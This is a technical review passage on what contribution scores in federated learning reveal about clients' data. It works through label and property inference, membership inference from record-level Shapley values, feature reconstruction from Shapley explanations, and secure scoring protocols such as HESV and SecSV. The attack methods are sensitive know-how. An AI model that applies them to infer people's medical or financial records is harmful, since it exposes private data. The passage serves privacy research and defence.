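Researchers have also tested membership inference on models trained on genomic data, which may be especially sensitive. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran a challenge that included such attacks. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) describes the method that ranked first against models without differential privacy and against those with very weak protection.

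### Labels and properties of a group

An update can reveal how many of a client's records have each label even when the server cannot reconstruct any of them. For a standard classifier trained on one batch, the gradient of the final layer's bias for a class is the average predicted probability of that class minus its actual share of the batch. Suppose an untrained model gives every patient a 50% chance of having a disease, and eight of the ten patients in the batch have it. The gradient for the disease class is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. The server knows the average prediction is about 0.5, so it can work out that about 80% of the patients have the disease.

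This calculation works as well for ten patients as for ten thousand. Later in training, the server has to estimate the average prediction, and several local steps make the result less exact. Du and colleagues cite attacks that infer label counts from several batches. They note that labels can themselves be sensitive, for example when they record what someone bought. With secure aggregation, the server would learn only the share for the whole federation, not for a particular hospital.

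Property inference targets a feature of the data that the model was not meant to learn. For example, an attacker might use a model that predicts gender to infer whether people in the training photos wear glasses (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2023, *Privacy and Fairness in Federated Learning*). In *RESFL* (2025), the attacker predicts a sensitive attribute from simple summaries of each client's update, such as its size in each layer and the share of positive and negative entries. The attacker learns how these summaries relate to the attribute from separate benchmark data, without access to any client's records.

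Lam and colleagues tested whether an update to a gender classifier revealed that many of a client's photos showed people of a particular race. The attack quickly became less accurate as they summed updates from more clients, but it stayed accurate when they first separated the sum into individual updates. Separating the updates also showed which client had many such photos. In the tests on sums, only the target client had many such photos. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is limiting because several clients' data may share a property.

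This kind of leak can harm an organisation commercially even if no individual is identifiable. For example, a bank might not want a competitor to learn how many of its loans default.

### What scoring adds to ordinary federated learning

Without secure aggregation, the server already receives every client's update, so all these attacks are possible before anyone computes a score. For ordinary averaging, the server can add each update to a running total and delete it immediately, but scoring requires it to keep the updates for a round or longer so that it can rebuild coalition models. The server must also know which updates came from the same client so that it can add up that client's scores.

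The server can learn more from a series of updates linked to the same client than from a single update. It can pick the rounds where reconstruction works best, combine evidence about the same records and track how the client's model changes. An attacker who broke into the server would also get months of updates instead of only the current round's.

Du and colleagues found that gradient inversion works mainly at the beginning of training, so scoring only late rounds might reduce the risk. But this would often leave out the rounds that matter most for the scores, because accuracy tends to rise fastest early on. GTG-Shapley skips rounds in which accuracy hardly changes, so it would tend to score mostly the rounds when updates are most vulnerable.

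Scoring reduces privacy much more if the federation previously used secure aggregation. Switching secure aggregation off exposes all individual updates for the first time, and leaving it on while requesting sums for many coalitions can also expose them.

Retraining also multiplies the number of updates. In an exact calculation with ten clients, each client belongs to 512 coalitions, so it takes part in 512 training runs instead of one. Zheng and colleagues warn that the additional models may leak more information. The method with a budget of 32 runs reduces this to about five runs per client, but in one of them the client trains alone, so secure aggregation cannot hide its updates among those of other clients.

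### Test data and local models

In the setting that Zheng and colleagues study, each client contributes a test set, and the server evaluates models on all of them together so that the scores don't depend on a single hospital's patients. But if ten hospitals each hold 20,000 records and send 1% of them to the server unencrypted, the server receives 2,000 patient records without an attack. The hospitals would then be pooling some of the records that the federation was formed to keep separate, in order to decide who gets paid.

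Test data can also be commercially sensitive. Zheng and colleagues point out that in some marketplaces, clients submit test data to specify the model they want to train and buy. A competitor could learn from these data which customers or products a company is interested in.

A shared test set can also make attacks on the training data easier. Du and colleagues treat knowledge of a client's data distribution as a strong assumption because clients do not have to reveal it, but clients may reveal it through the test records they share for accuracy-based scoring. The server could use those records to train a generative model for gradient inversion or to calibrate a membership test.

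The results of Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi suggest how much such data could help a malicious server. When the server altered the model without any sample data, it recovered 69% of a batch of 350 CIFAR-10 images. When it used one batch from the dataset's test split to guide the changes, it recovered 99%, although none of the test images were in the client's training data.

Public test data would avoid these leaks, but may not represent the clients' patients or customers well enough for fair scores.

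The models that the server builds for scoring are valuable too. In the three-hospital game, hospital A's model alone achieves 40 of the 66 points that all three hospitals reach together. When the server retrains coalitions, it receives this model in full, and a competitor that obtained a copy could use it without contributing any data. Deleting coalition models right after testing would reduce this risk, but the other hospitals would have to trust the server to do so.

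## What the scores themselves reveal

Suppose cryptography hides every update and every coalition model, so that clients receive only the shared model and their scores. A client's score still depends on the other clients' data, because it measures how much the client adds to what the others have. *Threshold KNN-Shapley* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes this dependence as unavoidable in any reasonable method of valuing data. Secure computation can keep the data from the server, but it does not stop a client from inferring things about the others from its score.

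### A newcomer with the same data

Suppose that hospital D joins the three-hospital game with data identical to C's, and that a second copy of the same records does not improve any model. C still adds 10 points if it joins first, 10 if only A or only B is there, and 6 if both are. Once D has joined, however, C adds nothing. With four clients, the weight in Shapley's formula is 1/4 for an empty coalition and 1/12 for a coalition of one or two, so C's Shapley value is

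10/4 + (10 + 10)/12 + 6/12 = 4.67.

Before D joined, it was 8.67. C's leave-one-out score falls from 6 to 0. C knows its own records have not changed, so it can attribute the drop to D. The table shows how C's scores would differ with other kinds of newcomer.

| D's data | C's Shapley value | C's leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|
| D has not joined | 8.67 | 6 |
| Useless | 8.67 | 6 |
| Useful, with no overlap | 8.67 | 6 |
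| Identical to A's or B's | 8.33 | 6 |
| Identical to C's | 4.67 | 0 |

In this game, a drop of almost half suggests an overlap with C in particular. A bank could learn this way that a new member serves the same kind of customers, which the new member may consider a trade secret.

C cannot tell from its own score whether D has only the same data or much more as well. In both cases C adds nothing when it joins after D, so its Shapley value is 4.67. If C can also see D's score, it can often tell the difference. A score of 4.67 for D would suggest that the two hospitals are interchangeable, while a higher one would show that D contributes something C does not.

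C would be less certain in a real federation. It would need scores from before and after D joined, computed with the same rule and test data. Scores also change for technical reasons, and C's loss in this example is only 6% of the total, far less than the largest shifts Geimer and his co-authors saw when they changed only the rule for combining updates.

### Separating a score into its parts

A client can learn more from its Shapley value if it already knows some of the marginal contributions used to calculate it. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues point out that even under secure aggregation, a client can build two coalition models itself. It can apply its own update to the previous model, and subtract its update from the new shared model to see what the others achieved.

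If the client has the test data, it can therefore calculate its own leave-one-out score, so it learns nothing new from being sent that score. The server or other clients may still learn something new from the score.

The Shapley value also includes coalitions that the client cannot build. In the original three-hospital game, C's value is

8.67 = 10/3 + x/6 + 6/3,

where x is the number of points C adds to A alone plus the number it adds to B alone. C can measure the 10 and the 6, so it can solve the equation and find that x is 20. Since C achieves 10 points by itself, it learns that it loses nothing, on balance, to overlap with A or B individually. The same calculation gives A an x of 70 instead of the 80 it would get without overlap. A therefore learns that 10 points of its contribution overlap with the other two hospitals, but not that the whole overlap is with B.

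The calculation becomes less informative as the federation grows. With ten clients, each client's Shapley value combines 512 marginal contributions, and the client can measure only two of them.

### Membership inference from scores for single records

Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested whether scores reveal that a particular record is in a dataset. They studied a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new record using the K most similar training records. Its Shapley values are unusually easy to compute exactly, so researchers often use them to value data.

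In their setting, each person gives one record to a trusted central server and receives a score for it. They cite a marketplace created by the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, where patients submit part of their medical records and companies pay for the data.

The attacker has a copy of someone's record and wants to know whether the server has it too. It submits the copy as its own and looks at the score. If the original is already there, the two records share the credit, so the score is usually lower. In the simplest case, K is 1 and only this record leads to the right prediction for a certain test record. The copy's score is then 1 if the original is absent and 1/2 if it is present.

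Real scores depend on many other records, so the attacker has to estimate what to expect:

1. It draws 32 random datasets from data similar to the server's.
2. For each one, it calculates the copy's score with the original included and with the original left out.
3. It fits a normal distribution to each of the two sets of scores.
4. It submits the copy to the server and receives the real score, φ.
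5. It calculates the likelihood ratio

Λ = p(φ | original present) / p(φ | original absent).

A large Λ means that the score is more typical of a dataset that contains the original.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues ran this attack on nine datasets with eight values of K, using 200 members of the server's dataset and 200 non-members. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

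The AUROC ranged from 0.502 to 0.765 across the 72 settings and was below 0.6 in 47 of them. With so few records, chance alone could produce an AUROC of about 0.55, so many of the lower results are hard to distinguish from guessing. But all 72 were above 0.5, which would be surprising if the scores contained no private information. The highest AUROC came from the CPU dataset with K = 1. On the same dataset, K = 11 gave only 0.512.

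The leak occurs even without exact copies. When Wang, Zhu and colleagues removed a record's nearest neighbour from the dataset, the record's score rose or fell noticeably, depending on the labels. They also proposed a variant of the score that considers all records within a fixed distance. The attack reached an AUROC of 0.80 on this variant, but adding noise reduced that to about the level of guessing.

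They call the attack a proof of concept and do not claim it is the best possible. A stronger attacker might submit many records, or several participants might pool their scores. But the attack already assumes the attacker has considerable advantages, including similar data and the ability to calculate any record's score in any dataset it constructs.

Lin and colleagues repeated the attack on five other tasks with datasets of only 15 to 22 records. They also studied federations of ten clients but did not attack the scores from them. No published experiment appears to have tested membership inference on scores for whole clients.

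Such an attack would probably be much harder. If a hospital's 10,000 records raise accuracy by 10 points, each record accounts for 0.001 points on average. With the 8,920 images in Liu and colleagues' test set, a single changed prediction moves a coalition's accuracy by 0.011 points. The effect of one more copy of an ordinary patient's record would be too small to distinguish from the randomness of training. An overlap between whole datasets, as between C and D, would be much easier to detect.

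### Reconstructing features from an explanation

Companies also use Shapley values to explain individual predictions. The players are then the features of one record, such as an applicant's income and age, and the utility is the model's output. A bank that rejects a loan application might tell the applicant how much each feature raised or lowered the result.

*Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values* (Luo, Jiang and Xiao, 2022) showed that someone who obtains such a report can often work out the applicant's data, even if the report omits that data. Suppose income is scaled from 0 to 1, a linear model's output rises by 0.5 for each unit of income, and the report compares the applicant with a reference person whose income is 0.4. If the Shapley value for income is 0.15, then 0.5 × (income − 0.4) = 0.15, so the applicant's income is 0.7.

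With a more complicated model, the attacker has to learn this relationship by querying the explanation service. If it has records similar to the applicant's, it can submit them and train a neural network to predict the features from the Shapley values. Otherwise, it can submit random records and estimate each feature by averaging its values in the records whose Shapley values for that feature are close to the one in the report. This works best when the feature's effect is roughly linear.

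Luo and his co-authors tested both approaches on services from Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure and on IBM's AI Explainability 360 software, using six real datasets and four types of model. The attacker with similar records used 100 queries to estimate the features, with an average error of about 10% of their range. In a test on census records, the error was 7.7% for this attack and 19.3% for random guesses drawn from the data's real distribution.

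Without similar records, the attacker could estimate only some of the features. Luo and colleagues summarise the share as at least 30%, with an average error of 14%, but in their detailed results for 100 queries it ranges from 28% to 95%, depending on the dataset and model. Features that strongly affected the prediction were the easiest to recover. On synthetic data with three important features out of twelve, the errors were 4% to 6% for those three and about 13% for the rest.

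These results apply only partly to federated learning, because the Shapley values in them explain a single prediction, not a client's contribution. An explanation contains one number for every feature of a single record, but a contribution score is one number for a client's entire dataset, which is far too little information to reconstruct thousands of records. An attacker can also easily query an explanation service many times, whereas a federation produces new scores only when it trains.

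The general approach could still work for a more modest goal, such as inferring the share of patients in a dataset who have a disease. A client with similar data could simulate many federations, record how the scores change with that share, and train a model to infer it from the real scores. Lin and colleagues list inferring dataset properties from Shapley values among unexplored attacks. No published test of this idea on client scores appears to exist either.

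### Exposing a partner's columns in vertical federated learning

Explanations pose a more direct risk in vertical federated learning. Suppose an insurer and an online retailer train a model on different features of their shared customers. To explain a prediction about one customer, the insurer asks for the Shapley value of every feature. Some of those features belong to the retailer, and their Shapley values may reveal what the retailer knows about that customer.

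*Interpret Federated Learning with Shapley Values* (Wang, 2019) proposes treating all of the partner's features as a single player. The partner switches them on or off together, and the insurer sees only their combined Shapley value. Wang tested this on census data with twelve features, assigning first three and then five of them to a simulated partner. Merging these features barely changed the Shapley values of the others.

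Wang did not test whether an attacker could still infer anything from the combined value. Merging probably helps more when the partner has many features, because different combinations can produce the same total, and it does nothing when the partner has only one.

Wang also suggests using the combined value to measure how much the partner's data are worth. A federation could average this value over many customers and pay the partner accordingly. The average would reveal much less about any one customer than the separate values, so a federation that needs only the average to set payments has no reason to release those.

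### Which outputs reveal the most

No published study appears to have compared attacks on the different outputs of client scoring, but we can still compare what a recipient could calculate from each output.

The utilities of all coalitions reveal the most, since anyone who has them can calculate every client's Shapley value and leave-one-out score. They also show which clients overlap, such as A and B in the three-hospital game, where neither hospital could tell this from its own Shapley value. A protocol that hides updates but publishes these utilities would therefore expose much more than reporting the scores requires. *SecDVA* (2026), a framework for valuing data before a sale, considers buyers who try to learn about the seller's dataset by obtaining such additional outputs or steering the calculation.

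Accuracy for each class can reveal more than overall accuracy. If overall accuracy drops by 3 points when a hospital leaves, there could be many reasons. But if accuracy on one rare disease, which makes up a tenth of the test set, drops from 80% to 50% and nothing else changes, the hospital probably holds most of the useful cases of that disease. Scores for each class can help a federation reward rare data, but they also show which clients hold it.

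Scores for each round give an attacker repeated measurements. Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran (2026) warn in *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* that repeated queries and comparisons can amplify a leak, even if each output is noisy. If D takes part in only half of 100 rounds, C can compare its own average score with and without D. If the random variation is independent from round to round, the difference between the two averages varies one-fifth as much as a single round's score. C would still have to allow for the usual decline in scores during training, and in a cross-silo federation it could usually make this comparison only when a member joins or leaves. Some inferences of this kind do not require scores. *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (2020) infers the quality of clients' data from the combined updates alone.

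Payments from a known budget can expose an overlap too. With $10,000 to divide, D's arrival would lower C's payment from $1,313 to $707, while A and B would each lose only about $50. How much this exposes depends on who sees the payments. If each hospital sees only its own, C learns about an overlap with its data. If all payments are public, an outsider can also see that C lost almost half its payment and that D now receives exactly as much as C. Fu and colleagues make a similar distinction for single records, and note that a privacy guarantee for telling each owner its own score generally does not cover publishing all the scores.

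In a small federation, ranks reveal the least. Three hospitals can be ranked in only six ways, apart from ties, and A would still be first and B second after D joined. But a tie between C and D would be suspicious, so the federation might want to break ties at random.

Rounding the scores is a compromise, but the evidence that it protects privacy is mixed. Luo and colleagues found that rounding each Shapley value to one of five levels had little effect on the attacker with similar records. With 14 features, five levels allow about six billion combinations, so different people rarely have the same explanation. The scores of three clients would have only 125 possible combinations, so rounding should hide more in a small federation. Lin and colleagues found that rounding usually weakened membership inference, but on one dataset the coarsest rounding protected records the least. Stronger protection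 also generally changed the order of the scores more, which in a federation could mean paying the wrong clients.

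## Whether high-scoring clients are easier to attack

A list of scores might also help an attacker choose a target. The shared model may depend more on a high-scoring client's records, and if it also memorises them, membership inference against that client should be easier. An attacker with limited time would then start with the highest-scoring clients. A list of payments would be just as useful, since higher scores earn higher payments.

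### A direct test on clients

El Mestari, Zuziak and colleagues tested this hypothesis in *Can Contributing More Put You at a Higher Leakage Risk?* (2025), using MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and the medical image dataset TissueMNIST. Their simulated federations had eight clients for the first two datasets and five for the others, and trained for 40 or 50 rounds. They divided each dataset among the clients in three ways: evenly, with randomly varying shares of each class, and with some classes held by only one client.

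In each round, El Mestari and colleagues recorded every client's Shapley value, with accuracy as the utility, and the success of a membership inference attack. They measured success by the true positive rate, the share of training records that the attack correctly identifies as members. The attacker could see a model's predictions but not its parameters, and trained five shadow models on similar data to imitate the target model. Because the attacker knows which records it used to train the shadow models, it can learn how predictions differ between members and non-members.

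Each federation ran twice, once without noise and once with two or three clients adding noise for differential privacy. For each client, the rank correlation between its Shapley values and the true positive rates over the rounds was then calculated. Without noise, 45 of the 78 correlations were significant at the 5% level; with noise, 62 of 78 were. The table counts the significant correlations by sign, out of 26 tests for each combination of data split and noise setting.

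| Data split | No noise, positive | No noise, negative | Noise, positive | Noise, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 10 | 4 | 7 | 13 |
| Varying class shares | 7 | 6 | 5 | 18 |
| Exclusive classes | 12 | 6 | 17 | 2 |
| Total | 29 | 16 | 29 | 33 |

These counts come from the published correlations. For two of the six combinations, the totals in the paper's text differ by one or two.

El Mestari and colleagues had decided to accept a relationship only if at least 95% of the tests were significant. Neither set of runs met this standard, and they concluded that using contribution scores does not substantially increase privacy risks.

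### Why the test is inconclusive

The 95% standard is too strict to support that conclusion. If scores and attack success were unrelated and the tests were valid, about 5% of the tests, or four out of 78, would be significant by chance. El Mestari and colleagues required 75 to be significant. If there were a real relationship in every case and each test had an 80% chance of detecting it, about 62 tests would be significant. That would fail the standard, and it is the number they found in the runs with noise.

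The many significant results are not good evidence of a relationship either, because the tests treat rounds as independent when a client's values in one round depend heavily on earlier rounds. Shapley values tend to shrink towards zero as the model stops improving, while attack success may rise as the model fits its training records more closely. Two such trends are correlated even if neither affects the other. An ordinary correlation test gives a significant result for two unrelated 50-step random walks more than half the time. El Mestari and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may produce false positives for a similar reason, and their checks could not rule out trends in the data.

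The signs of the correlations are also too unstable to help an attacker. In the runs with noise, 18 of the 23 significant correlations were negative when class shares varied, but 17 of 19 were positive when clients had exclusive classes.

A more basic problem is that each correlation compares a single client's rounds, not different clients. Suppose hospital A's score falls from 10 to 8 to 6 over three rounds, while the true positive rate for its records rises from 70% to 72% to 74%. Hospital B's score falls from 3 to 2 to 1, and its rate rises from 50% to 52% to 54%. The correlation for each hospital is −1, yet A has the higher score and the higher rate in every round. An attacker choosing between A and B would need to compare the two hospitals, which these tests do not do.

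The true positive rate also means little without the false positive rate, the share of non-members that the attack wrongly identifies as members. An attack that labels every record as a member has a true positive rate of 100% but reveals nothing about which records are members. If a model becomes more confident about all images during training, both rates can rise without any additional leak.

The results for CIFAR-10 appear to contain an error. All 15 correlations and their p-values are identical with and without noise, which is extremely unlikely for separate training runs. El Mestari and colleagues report that in the runs with noise, when the data were evenly divided, the correlation was positive for clients that added noise and negative for the others. The duplicated values follow this pattern, so they may come from those runs. Excluding CIFAR-10, 34 of 63 tests are significant without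 noise and 51 of 63 with it, so the error doesn't change the overall results much.

### Valuable records and vulnerable records

There is more evidence about individual records. Wen, Backes and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding Data Importance in Machine Learning Attacks*, used a nearest-neighbour Shapley value to rank the training images in several datasets, then compared the 10,000 most valuable with the 10,000 least valuable. Their main attack tried to identify training images by measuring how much an image had to change before the model classified it differently, on the assumption that training images need larger changes. At a false positive rate of 1%, the true positive rate was 10.2 times higher for the most valuable images on CIFAR-10 and 27.9 times higher on TinyImageNet.

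Three other membership attacks also worked better on valuable images, but value made no clear difference to attacks that inferred sensitive attributes or reconstructed training data. An attacker may not need the official values. When Wen and colleagues estimated the values of CIFAR-10 images from a sample of 10,000, the estimates correlated at 0.957 with the values from the whole dataset.

*SHAPR* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2021) uses a record's Shapley value as a measure of its membership risk, and classifies the record as at risk if the value is above zero. The paper checks this with the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which uses the same kind of ratio as the attack on record scores but calculates it from a model's predictions. Across ten datasets, 89% to 100% of the training records that LiRA identified had positive Shapley values.

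But a rule that classified every record as at risk would reach 100%. For a dataset of credit applicants, the published figures imply that LiRA identified only about half of the records with positive values. The results therefore show that most of the vulnerable records are useful to the model, but not that the most useful records are the most vulnerable.

A different weakness of Wen and colleagues' results is that their attacks apply the same threshold to all records, or to all records in a class, and valuable records tend to be easy ones with low loss. Suppose a model gives the correct label of an ordinary X-ray a probability of 99% if the X-ray was in the training data and 98% if it was not. For an unusual X-ray, the probabilities are 60% and 20%. An attack that classifies every record above 95% as a member will always select the ordinary X-ray and never the unusual one, although only the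 unusual one's probability depends much on membership.

LiRA avoids this problem by comparing each record's result with the results expected for that record. *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (2024) confirms that a record's final loss poorly predicts its vulnerability to LiRA. When simple measures like this were used to pick the riskiest 5% of records, only about 20% of those picked were among the most vulnerable, compared with 76% for a measure based on how the loss changed during training.

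In *WaKA*, Mesana, Bénesse and colleagues (2024) used LiRA to attack nearest-neighbour models and found that records with very high or very low Shapley values were more vulnerable than those in between. Records that harmed the model's accuracy were consistently easy to attack. A record's effect on the model's prediction for that same record was a better guide to its risk than its value for predicting other records.

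Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, help explain this with a formula for linear regression. The more a record's own presence in the training data lowers the model's loss on it, the easier membership inference becomes. On average, this reduction is approximately

2ε²h / (n − p),

where n is the number of training records and p is the number of parameters. The leverage h measures how unusual the record's features are, and ε is the difference between its outcome and the one that the true relationship predicts.

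For example, suppose n − p is 1,000. A typical record with h = 10 and ε = 1 has a reduction of 0.02, while an unusual one with h = 30 and ε = 3 has a reduction 27 times as large, 0.54. The unusual record is much more exposed, but its misleading outcome may make it useless or even harmful for predicting other patients' outcomes. With ten times as much data, both reductions would be about a tenth as large.

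### From records to clients

A client's score depends on the number, quality and rarity of its records, and these factors can affect privacy risk in opposite ways. Suppose one hospital has 10,000 ordinary records, another has 200 records of a rare disease, and both have a Shapley value of 10 points. The average contribution per record is 0.001 points at the first hospital and 0.05 at the second. Despite the equal scores, the second hospital's patients are probably much easier to identify as members of the training data.

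Clients with more data often receive higher scores, but their records may also be harder for an attacker to identify. The formula from Dorseuil and colleagues implies that each record becomes less exposed as the training set grows. If this also holds for the updates that a client computes from its own data, the top-scoring client could be one of the safest in a federation where dataset sizes vary greatly.

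Overlap with other clients' data, by contrast, lowers a client's score and also makes the model change less when one of the client's records is removed. A client with unique data may therefore have both a high score and a high risk. The hypothesis that high-scoring clients are easier to attack is most plausible for federations whose clients have similar amounts of data but differ in how much their data overlaps.

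The sum of a client's record-level values generally differs from the client's own Shapley value, so adding them up does not solve the problem. The closest evidence about groups comes from Duddu and colleagues, who averaged record-level values by gender or race in three datasets and found that groups with higher averages were easier to attack. But this result may not apply to client scores, because the averages do not depend directly on group size and each group was part of a central dataset.

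A client's risk also depends on who else takes part. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) found that removing the most vulnerable records made other, previously safe records vulnerable. Duddu and colleagues removed up to half of the training records, starting with the most valuable, and found that the risk scores of the rest did not consistently fall. A federation therefore cannot assume that excluding its most vulnerable client would make the others safer.

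### An experiment that could decide the question

A better experiment would compare clients within the same federation and repeat the comparison across many independently generated federations. In a single federation of five clients, a rank correlation between score and risk is significant at the 5% level only if the two rankings match perfectly or are exactly reversed. Using a few hundred federations, and counting each federation rather than each round as one observation, would give a useful estimate of the average correlation.

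Each client would randomly set aside half of its records before training. The attacker would have to tell these apart from the records the client trained on. Without this random split, an attack might succeed just by recognising what a particular hospital's patients look like.

The attack should judge each record individually, as LiRA does, and the researchers should compare clients at the same false positive rate. This requires plenty of data, since a 1% rate allows only ten false positives among 1,000 non-members. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that LiRA becomes much less precise on well-regularised models and that its most confident identifications are unstable, although its overall ranking of records remains informative. The experiment should therefore use realistic training methods, repeat each attack and report AUROC as well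 as the true positive rate.

To find out why scores and risk are related, the researchers would vary dataset size, overlap and label quality separately. They would also need to control how long clients train between rounds. *Source Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) argues that more local training and more uneven data make it easier to trace a record to a particular client. Computing Shapley values exactly would rule out poorly estimated scores as the reason for a negative result. With five clients, this means evaluating 32 coalitions per federation, which is feasible for small models.

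The attacks should target both the shared model, which other clients can see, and each client's update, which the server can see in most scoring schemes. A server that can attack every client with little effort has little need to choose targets by score, so the scores may matter more to an attacker with fewer resources.

The deciding test would compare three attackers who can each target only one client. The first chooses at random, the second knows how many records each client has, and the third also knows the scores. If the third attacker does clearly better than the second, publishing scores creates an additional risk. If the difference is close to zero and the margin of error is narrow, the scores barely help an attacker choose a target. If the margin of error is wide, the question remains open, no matter how many individual tests find no significant difference.

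## Computing scores while client updates stay hidden

A server has two ways to score clients without reading their updates. It can test encrypted models, which takes a lot of computing time, or it can leave secure aggregation on and estimate contributions from the few models still available, which is much faster but less exact.

### Testing encrypted models

Zheng and colleagues developed two protocols, HESV and SecSV, for cross-silo federations. Both compute the federated Shapley value of Wang and colleagues, which doesn't require clients to retrain. They protect the clients' test data as well as their models.

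HESV uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. One client creates a public key for encryption and a private key for decryption, and sends both to the other clients but not to the server. Each client then encrypts its local models and test records and uploads them. For every coalition in every round, the server averages the members' encrypted models and tests the result:

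1. The server applies the first layer of the encrypted network to the encrypted test records, using only additions and multiplications.
2. The next operation, the activation function, is usually hard to compute under encryption. The server therefore sends the layer's output to a client, which decrypts it, applies the function, encrypts the result and returns it.
3. They repeat this for each layer, with different clients taking turns. The last client turns the final output into predicted labels and encrypts them.
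4. The server subtracts the predictions from the true labels, still under encryption. Another client decrypts the differences and tells the server how many are zero, which is the number of correct predictions.

The clients take turns because a client that saw both the input and the output of a layer could solve for that layer's weights. The protocols therefore need at least four clients, so the three hospitals in the earlier example could not use them safely. Ruling out an attack that spans several layers requires two more clients than the network has layers, or 12 clients for a ten-layer network. Zheng and colleagues argue that a federation can ignore this attack because it requires a client to send many random queries, which an honest-but-curious client would not do.

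### Splitting the test data between two servers

HESV is slow mainly because it multiplies encrypted weights by encrypted records. SecSV avoids this by adding a second server and protecting the test records with secret sharing. A client splits each number in its test records into two shares that each look random on their own but add up to the original. For example, if all arithmetic wraps around at 101, the client can split 7 into 58 and 50, because 58 + 50 = 108 and 108 − 101 = 7.

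Each server receives one share of every record and applies the encrypted layer to it. For a weight of 3, the servers get 3 × 58 = 174 and 3 × 50 = 150, which wrap around to 73 and 49. These add up to 122, which wraps around to 21, the same as 3 × 7. The weights stay encrypted, but the shares do not have to be, which saves time because multiplying an encrypted number by an ordinary one is much faster than multiplying two encrypted numbers.

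SecSV also skips many test records. If two models both classify a record correctly, the server counts their average as correct too, without testing it. Suppose hospital A's model gives a sick patient scores of 0.8 for "sick" and 0.3 for "healthy", and B's gives 0.6 and 0.5. Their average gives 0.7 and 0.4, so it is also right. Zheng and colleagues prove that the average of two correct models is always correct for linear classifiers. This can fail for neural networks, but in their experiments the server wrongly skipped only a tiny share of the records.

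The tests used five clients and ten rounds on one workstation. The table shows running times without parallel processing. The unencrypted times and the times with skipping are calculated from the published speed ratios. The error is the distance between SecSV's scores with skipping and the exact scores.

| Task and model | Unencrypted | HESV | SecSV, all records | SecSV with skipping | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
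| News topics, logistic regression | 2.6 min | 73 min | 18 min | 10 min | 0.001 |
| Bank marketing, logistic regression | 3.6 min | 49 min | 2.3 min | 1.3 min | 0.001 |
| MNIST digits, convolutional network | 17 min | 76 h | 11 h | 3 h | 0.006 |
| RNA targets, recurrent network | 2.4 h | 114 h | 21 h | 9.7 h | 0.018 |

With skipping, SecSV was 7.2 to 36.6 times as fast as HESV, with little loss of accuracy. If the five clients shared an accuracy gain of 0.8 equally, the error of 0.006 on MNIST would be about 2%. On the RNA task, the error was already 0.017 when SecSV tested every record, so most of it did not come from skipping.

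The unencrypted version was slower than SecSV on the bank data, so it probably could have been faster. Zheng and colleagues note that encryption could look even slower by comparison if the unencrypted version ran on graphics processors.

These networks were small, with 64 by 256 weights in the largest fully connected layer, and the number of coalitions doubles with every client. Ten clients form 33 times as many non-empty coalitions as five, so the three hours for MNIST would become about four days if the time per coalition stayed the same. Sampling helps little in small federations. With five clients, two common sampling methods still tested every coalition, so they saved no time, and their scores were less accurate. A third, KernelSHAP, skipped some coalitions, but its errors reached 0.21.

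### Whom the clients have to trust

SecSV is faster than HESV but relies on the two servers not sharing information. If the servers pooled their shares, they could read every test record. Zheng and colleagues suggest using two cloud companies, which would risk their reputations by colluding.

Both protocols also require trust in every client, because each has the private key. If a server passed hospital A's encrypted model to hospital B, B could decrypt it. With HESV, this would expose A's test records too. A hospital consortium may accept this risk, but competing banks have more reason to worry about it.

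Encryption also doesn't hide the test results. The server learns the accuracy of every coalition's model, including the models of single clients. In HESV, it receives a separate count of correct predictions for each client's test set, so it can see that A's model works well on B's patients but badly on C's. In SecSV, the main server even learns which test records each model classifies correctly, although it cannot read the records. These results would make overlaps between the hospitals' data easy to see.

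### Scoring groups on a blockchain

*Transparent Contribution Evaluation for Secure Federated Learning on Blockchain* (Ma, Cao and Xiong, 2021) removes the server. The clients maintain a blockchain, and in each round they choose a leader to combine the updates and compute the scores. The other clients repeat the calculation and accept the result only if they get the same answer. A dishonest leader cannot change the scores as long as most clients are honest.

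Everyone can read the blockchain, so the clients have to hide their updates from each other. In each round, the protocol randomly divides them into groups and uses secure aggregation within each group. It then treats the groups as the players:

1. It calculates the average model of each group.
2. It averages these models to build a model for every coalition of groups.
3. It computes each group's Shapley value and divides it equally among the members.
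4. It adds up each client's scores over all rounds.

With nine clients in three groups, there are eight coalitions instead of 512, and each client's update stays hidden among the three in its group. Ma and colleagues tested nine clients on a small set of handwritten digits, with more noise in some clients' data than in others'. Scoring took 3 seconds with three groups and 77 seconds with nine, compared with 316 seconds for full retraining. When the clients' data differed in quality, more groups brought the scores closer to the Shapley values from retraining. But each group then has fewer clients, and with nine groups every client's model is public.

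Dividing a group's value equally among its members favours weak clients. Suppose four clients always add 40, 20, 10 and 0 points, whoever else takes part. If the protocol pairs them at random each round, their average scores approach 25, 18.3, 15 and 11.7. These scores rank the clients correctly, but the client that adds nothing receives a sixth of the budget.

Changing the groups every round makes it possible to tell strong clients from weak ones, but it also publishes sums for different sets of clients, which could help someone isolate a single client's update late in training. Keeping the same groups would avoid this, but the members of a group would then always receive equal scores.

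### Four models that a client can test

With ordinary secure aggregation over all clients, the server has only the old model and the new one, but each client can build two more from its own update. Pejó, Biczók and Ács proposed in 2021 to base scores on all four. Let M₀ be the shared model before the round, M the model after it, and Uᵢ client i's update multiplied by its weight in the average. Client i can then test four models:

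- M₀, the old model
- M, the new model
- M₀ + Uᵢ, the old model plus its own update
- M − Uᵢ, the new model without its own update

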